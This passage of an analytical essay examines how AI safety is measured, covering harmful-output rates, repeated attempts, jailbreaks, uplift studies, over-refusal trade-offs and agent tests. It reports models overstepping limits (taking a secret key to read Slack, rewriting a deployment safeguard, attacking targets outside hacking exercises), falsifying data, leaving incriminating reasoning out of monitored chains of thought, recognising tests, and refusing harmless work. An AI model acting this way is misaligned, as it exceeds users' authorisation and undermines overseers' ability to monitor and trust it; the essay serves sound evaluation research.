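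Judge errors are a serious problem at such low rates. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would add 10 failures per 100,000, most of the 13.7 for violence. People could check for these errors by reading the flagged conversations, but that would expose users' private messages. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which describes a detector for psychological risk factors in chatbot conversations, recommends testing such detectors on synthetic or public conversations instead. It warns that the probabilities they assign may not be accurate on real traffic, and that a flagged conversation is not evidence of harm to that user.

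To protect privacy, OpenAI's researchers removed identifying details automatically and published only totals. They included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers, software that calls the models directly, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Someone planning a crime might well prefer a temporary chat, so the counts may miss a lot of deliberate misuse.

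Outsiders can't check the figures, because only the company has the conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tested WildChat as a public substitute by having each new model respond to 100,000 of its conversations. The estimates differed from the rates in use by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time. The WildChat estimates are good enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but too imprecise for most choices between similar models. They may be less accurate for other companies' models, since WildChat's conversations were with ChatGPT.

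### Failures too rare for a test to find

Even a very large sample can miss a rare disaster. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Prompt catalogues are much smaller than that. If a model passes all n independent trials, the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the solution of:

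(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a model produces no failures in n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n for large n. A model with no failures in 1,000 trials could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. To bring the limit down to one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

The 3/n limit is too low for many catalogues because their prompts are not independent. If 1,000 prompts are about 333 ideas, each worded three ways, and a model treats all three versions alike, the limit is about 0.9% rather than 0.3%. The limit also doesn't apply to requests unlike those on the test.

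A tester can learn more from the same requests by measuring how close the model came to failing. A model may refuse a request on one try and comply on the next, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated each request's probability of producing harmful content. They examined how the highest probability in a set rises as the set grows, then extended that trend to much larger sets. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

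That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a factor of ten either way leaves a wide range. Each forecast relies on only the ten highest probabilities in the test set and assumes that later requests come from the same population as those in the test. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues also measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of a useful answer.

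### Users who keep trying

Most catalogues record one response to each prompt, but a user who gets a refusal can simply ask again. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful output, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Doubling the chance per attempt to 0.2% raises this to 86%. So when one model fails half as often as another on single attempts, someone this persistent is only about a quarter less likely to succeed with it.

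If every request has a 0.1% chance of success, 63% of people who each repeat one request 1,000 times will succeed at least once. If half of the requests never succeed and the other half succeed 0.2% of the time, the average is still 0.1%, but only 43% of people will succeed. To predict what persistent users can get, a tester has to know how the risk varies across requests, which can't be measured from one response per prompt.

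Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this by sending each of StrongREJECT's 313 requests to five small models 10,000 times, without any jailbreak:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
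| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one try per request, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 give harmful answers to a similar number of requests, but after 10,000 tries Llama has done so for nearly three times as many. More tries can also reverse the ranking of two models. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 up to about 1,000 tries per request, and to more requests after that.

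Some of these successes may be the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would produce at least one false success for 63% of requests after 10,000 tries. Olmo's figure of 17.9% suggests that the judge makes such mistakes much less often than once in 10,000 responses, at least on Olmo's responses. The models are also small, and most people would give up long before 10,000 attempts, although a program could make them all.

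Real users also reword their requests. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the requests in 25 ways, with no attempt to trick the tested models. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. A user who tries several wordings may therefore need far fewer attempts to get a harmful answer than someone who repeats a single wording. A company could limit the danger by restricting accounts that send many harmful requests, but a test of the model alone would not measure that safeguard's effect.

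### Whether the answer would help anyone

When someone asks for practical help, such as instructions for a weapon, the severity depends largely on whether the answer works. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a safe way to test whether answers obtained with jailbreaks are any good. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, then used eight types of jailbreak to get past the refusals and checked the answers. Their measure is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

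loss = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

A model that solves 90% of problems normally and 45% after a jailbreak has lost 50% of its accuracy. The largest loss in the experiment was 92%, while some jailbreaks reduced accuracy very little. Two jailbreaks with the same success rate can therefore give an attacker answers of very different quality. School mathematics is only a stand-in for dangerous tasks, but the experiment shows that getting past a refusal doesn't always restore the model's full ability.

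Some of the false answers models give are deliberate, like those Wu and colleagues took from a 2025 study. They also found that about 40% of the 807 responses they sampled from five jailbreak datasets were ordered procedures, in which small errors accumulate. If each of ten steps has an independent 90% chance of being right, there is only about a 35% chance that all ten are right. But a user who can recognise and fix a wrong step may still benefit from a flawed answer.

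The most direct evidence about severity comes from uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that mimic the steps of producing a virus.

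Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated, in an analysis they added after seeing the results, that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit is therefore likely but not certain.

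AI helped beginners more clearly on tasks they could do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a study of 57 novices. Scale Labs, which helped run the study, says novices with AI consistently beat those with internet search alone and outperformed trained experts on several tests. A critical commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to only 17%. Most of the tests were sets of questions, and a good score on them doesn't mean a person could do the work in a laboratory.

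One explanation for the laboratory result is that beginners lack manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that wrong advice also contributed. In one task, 60 people with AI got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis had counted 56 of them as choosing correctly, but only 29 used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes behind the bad plans, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. If a developer's next model gives better advice and still complies with 3% of harmful requests, its expected harm rises but its harmful-output rate doesn't change.

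## Unsafe behaviour that a count of outputs misses

A model with a lower harmful-output rate is safer overall only if nothing outside the count offsets the improvement (premise 6). The easiest way to lower the rate is to refuse more requests, but a rate calculated only from harmful requests can't measure the harm those extra refusals do.

### Refusing harmless requests

Since refusing everything would earn a perfect score, developers run a second test on harmless requests, such as a parent's question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and report the share that the model refuses. *Section 8*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, gives both results for Claude Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6:

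| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 0.71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 0.06% |

Mythos Preview produced harmful outputs about three times as often as Opus 4.6 (2.16% against 0.73%), but it refused only about a twelfth as many harmless requests, which a count of harmful outputs doesn't show. Almost all of the gap in harmful outputs came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. A gap of over 20 points in that category would add only 1.4 points to the overall rate if the category held about 7% of the prompts or fewer.

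Signal detection theory separates how strict a model is from how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. Its measure is:

d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z is 0 for 50%, about 2 for 97.7% and about −2 for 2.3%. A model that refused 99% of all requests, harmful or harmless, would have a harmful-output rate of at most 1% and a d′ of 0. If every harmless response in the table counts as a refusal, d′ is about 4.9 for Opus 4.6 and 5.3 for Mythos Preview. On these figures, Mythos Preview is slightly better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones and is also more lenient. But the difference is small and depends heavily on the 0.06%, which may represent only a few refusals.

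Whether the extra leniency is worth it depends on what people ask. Suppose that one in 1,000 requests is harmful and that the models respond in real use at the same rates as in the test. Out of 100,000 requests, Mythos Preview would give about 1.4 more harmful answers than Opus 4.6 and about 650 fewer needless refusals. Opus 4.6 is the better choice only if one harmful answer is worse than about 450 needless refusals. Most people would say that a harmful answer about biological weapons is that bad, but many would disagree for questions about recreational drugs, which is where the models differ.

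Nobody has to settle that question if one model does better on one test and at least as well on the other, a result economists call a Pareto improvement. OpenAI reports one for GPT-6 Astra over its GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. Other upgrades involved a trade-off. In Anthropic's coding tests related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

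Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports how the model behaved as a coding and computer-use agent. Of the models tested, it had the highest rate of helping with harmless security tasks and dual-use ones, which could serve attackers as well as defenders, and the lowest rate of refusing malicious ones. It would therefore rank first or last depending on which rate was used. In single-question tests, it rarely refused harmless requests, and its harmless-response rate was slightly below that of Opus 5, mainly because of questions about illegal substances.

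### Harm through actions

An AI agent acts through tools such as a web browser or a company's database, so it can do damage even when every sentence it writes is acceptable. In one test in the Astra system card, a user asked the model to find out why people were getting duplicate notifications. Astra looked inside a running service's settings, took the service's secret access key without the user's permission, and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. In another test, a safeguard allowed changes to go live only from a company's main copy of its code. Astra rewrote the safeguard to permit an exception and then tried to use the exception.

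A catalogue of harmful prompts would have missed both actions, because the users asked for ordinary engineering work. Adding their requests would not have helped much, because the judge in most catalogues reads a written answer, and here the agent committed the violation partway through the job. Judging the action would also require knowing what the user had authorised, since an otherwise routine command can be a violation if the user hasn't permitted it.

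These examples come from a simulation in which OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept the earlier part of each conversation fixed, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the final turn. Another model simulated the tools' replies, and a monitoring model graded any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 (0.063% of tasks) and Sol 73 (0.135%), and neither received any at grade 4. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction from Sol to Astra runs from about 30% to 70%. Astra did worse than Sol on one kind of misbehavior, searching for passwords and keys.

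The monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehavior than Sol's. OpenAI judged misbehavior from the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. This would explain the whole difference only if the monitor caught Astra's serious misbehavior less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely for deleted data, which leaves other traces, but more plausible for subtler misbehavior.

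OpenAI also put its models in imitation workplaces with email, browsers and sales software. It made the tasks deliberately treacherous, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, though each had a safe solution. These are some of the rates of unwanted outcomes, first for the model alone and then with a "confirmation policy", instructions that tell the agent when to stop and ask the user:

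| Outcome | Sol alone | Astra alone | Sol with policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Leaked data | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

Astra did better in every row, but its advantage shrank from more than fivefold to less than threefold when both models had the policy, which users get by default. The policy also reversed the order of two older models. GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly worse than Sol without it (19.7% against 18.8%) and slightly better with it (7.2% against 8.0%). The gaps are small, so chance may explain the swap. Even so, someone choosing an agent needs the figures for the setup they will use.

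Agents have also caused trouble outside simulations. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed what it calls the Hugging Face incident, which involved models older than Astra. The incident centered on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent proves it has broken into a target by retrieving a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI describes the models' behavior as meaningfully more severe than the usual misbehavior in coding, such as overstating success. It later tightened its controls on training and testing.

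A harmful-output rate would not have captured this. The assigned exercise was itself an attack on a computer system, which the agent had permission to carry out. A judge that labels text as help with hacking would give the same label to an agent that stays within the exercise and one that attacks something else.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test for this difference. For the hardest ExploitGym problems, it planted a second flag as a decoy in the equipment around the exercise, where an agent had no legitimate reason to look. At its highest reasoning setting and without production safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

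### When a model recognises a test

Six days after publication, OpenAI added a note to the system card warning against treating that zero as proof of reliability: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings."

In another test in the same system card, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%), including trying to get harmful code accepted into other people's open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. No real system was within reach, but Astra attacked outside targets in these exercises even though it had never touched OpenAI's decoy in a related test.

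Either result is hard to interpret because models often recognise tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that at one high reasoning setting Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo also gave Astra a simulated research task, in which it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Because Astra often showed awareness of being tested and the testing period was short, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

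A simple formula shows how awareness can distort a failure rate:

observed rate = (1 − a) × f + a × g

Here a is the share of cases in which the model recognises the test, f is its failure rate when it doesn't, and g is its failure rate when it does. If a model recognises half the cases and never fails in those, an observed rate of 2% means that f is 4%. This factor of two is small compared with the other uncertainties in this kind of testing. The distortion could be much larger if the model recognises precisely the scenarios in which it would otherwise fail. A test made up of such scenarios might show no failures at all, however high the failure rate in real use.

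Tests can also overstate the danger, because a model that decides its surroundings are fake may take risks that it would avoid with real people and data. Astra frequently raised the possibility in its reasoning that the British institute's exercises were simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacked outside targets only when it correctly judged them to be simulated, the 12% would be much weaker evidence of danger. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted.

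In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness and still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol. Awareness that appears in the reasoning therefore does not explain Astra's advantage, but this method cannot rule out an effect from awareness that does not appear there.

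Anthropic reports similar difficulties. *Section 4a*, from the same online summary as the refusal figures above, reports that evaluation awareness was about 30% higher in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. It attributes the increase more to how the model phrases refusals than to a change in its reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

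Whether a model recognises that it is being tested probably matters less for a prompt catalogue than for a test of agents. A blunt request for help with fraud looks much the same from a tester as from a fraudster, so a model that refuses because it suspects a test will usually refuse the fraudster too. But an agent that has found a secret key can do harm by using it only if the company that owns the key is real.

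### The model and the product around it

Most of OpenAI's tests above ran without the safeguards that its products add to the model, and those safeguards can make a large difference. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products that use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply to use Mythos. A single harmful-output rate for the underlying model would not describe both products.

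In most Claude applications, the safeguards pass a flagged request to another model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Companies that reach the model through Anthropic's programming interface, the API, have to configure this fallback themselves. The product's harmful-output rate then depends on two models:

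product rate = (1 − q) × r₁ + q × r₂

Here q is the share of harmful requests that the safeguards flag, r₁ is the main model's harmful-output rate on the requests that get through, and r₂ is the fallback model's rate on the flagged ones. If q is 95%, r₁ is 3% and r₂ is 1%, the product rate is about 1.1%, and the fallback model produces 86% of the harmful outputs. Someone who tested only the main model would overstate the product's rate and miss the source of most of its failures. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), points to a real case in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, where every successful attack ran on the fallback model. The fallback may still be worth having, since a weaker model's answer is probably less useful to an attacker.

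A model's safety also depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives it. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, whose system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. An app that another company builds on the same model may therefore be less safe than claude.ai. Companies can also treat individual accounts differently. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can apply stricter limits to users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI's monitoring can pause or stop an agent that appears to be exceeding its instructions. Based on retrospective tests, OpenAI believes that the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but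 outsiders can't easily check this.

Safeguards can bring back the over-refusal that developers trained out of the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on one outside test of long assignments, where the safeguards flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology. The testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, but still barred dual-use work such as virology. An over-refusal rate measured on the model without its safeguards would not have shown these refusals or the later cut in blocks.

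Outside testers also have to decide whether to count the fallback model's answers towards Fable 5's score. The company Artificial Analysis included them. Vals AI published two scores, one that included them and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Testers who count harmful outputs face the same choice, and they can make it only if they know when a fallback has happened. At first, Anthropic did not tell users when it limited Fable 5's help with some requests about developing advanced language models. The software developer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and made the fallback visible.

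A product can also be less safe than the bare model. An attacker can plant instructions in the web pages and emails that an agent reads, which is called prompt injection. A chatbot without tools faces little of this danger. A catalogue of harmful requests doesn't cover these attacks, because the user has asked for nothing harmful. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards on against 1,810 such attacks. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

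Long conversations create other opportunities for unsafe behaviour. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 on Anthropic's standard tests overall, but in conversations of several turns it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic also found that in long conversations Opus 5 sometimes gave longer and more detailed answers than was desirable when the aim was to reduce harm to someone already taking a risk.

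### The case for counting

Defenders of prompt catalogues have a good answer to much of this criticism, which is that running the same count on every new model catches regressions that broader tests can miss. Mythos Preview improved on essentially all the measures in Anthropic's main alignment audit, yet in the count it gave harmful answers to over a quarter of the harmful requests about illegal substances. A fixed set of prompts is an inexpensive way to find such problems so that the developer can fix them.

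Outsiders can also repeat a count, since anyone with access to a model can send it a few hundred published requests and store the answers. Agent tests require far more cooperation from the developer. Apollo had access to Astra for three days and could read its reasoning on only two of them. It had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 because it couldn't read Sol's reasoning.

For many kinds of misuse, and for vulnerable users, the danger comes from the written answer. One bad reply may be enough to harm someone in crisis who asks about ways to die, even when the model uses no tools and has no hidden plan. Counting such replies measures harm more directly than most safety tests do, provided the prompts resemble what people in crisis really write.

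Defenders can also argue that premise 6 fails only because testers have counted too few things. This is largely right. Needless refusals, unauthorised purchases and successful prompt injections can all be counted, as the workplace results above were, and more counting is the practical remedy for most of the omissions described here. But several counts don't produce a single verdict. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far on the company's alignment audit, but the same model refused malicious security requests least often. Whether it is safer than Opus 5 depends on how much weight a buyer gives each result.

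A company can use counts of harmful outputs to claim that a new model gives fewer harmful answers to certain kinds of request than the old one, without refusing more harmless requests, as long as it publishes both rates and states which safeguards were on. Claims about the model's work as an agent need separate tests. OpenAI has run such tests for Astra, and together they are good evidence that Astra oversteps its instructions less often than Sol. They don't establish that Astra is safe to leave unsupervised, given the 3% of workplace tasks that still went wrong under the default policy and the attacks in the British institute's exercises.

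Even when a model does misbehave less often, a count of its harmful outputs doesn't measure how people respond to the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, expects people to give a more capable model more important work and less supervision. The post also relays Anthropic's view that Mythos can be both the company's most aligned model and the one whose failures are most dangerous.
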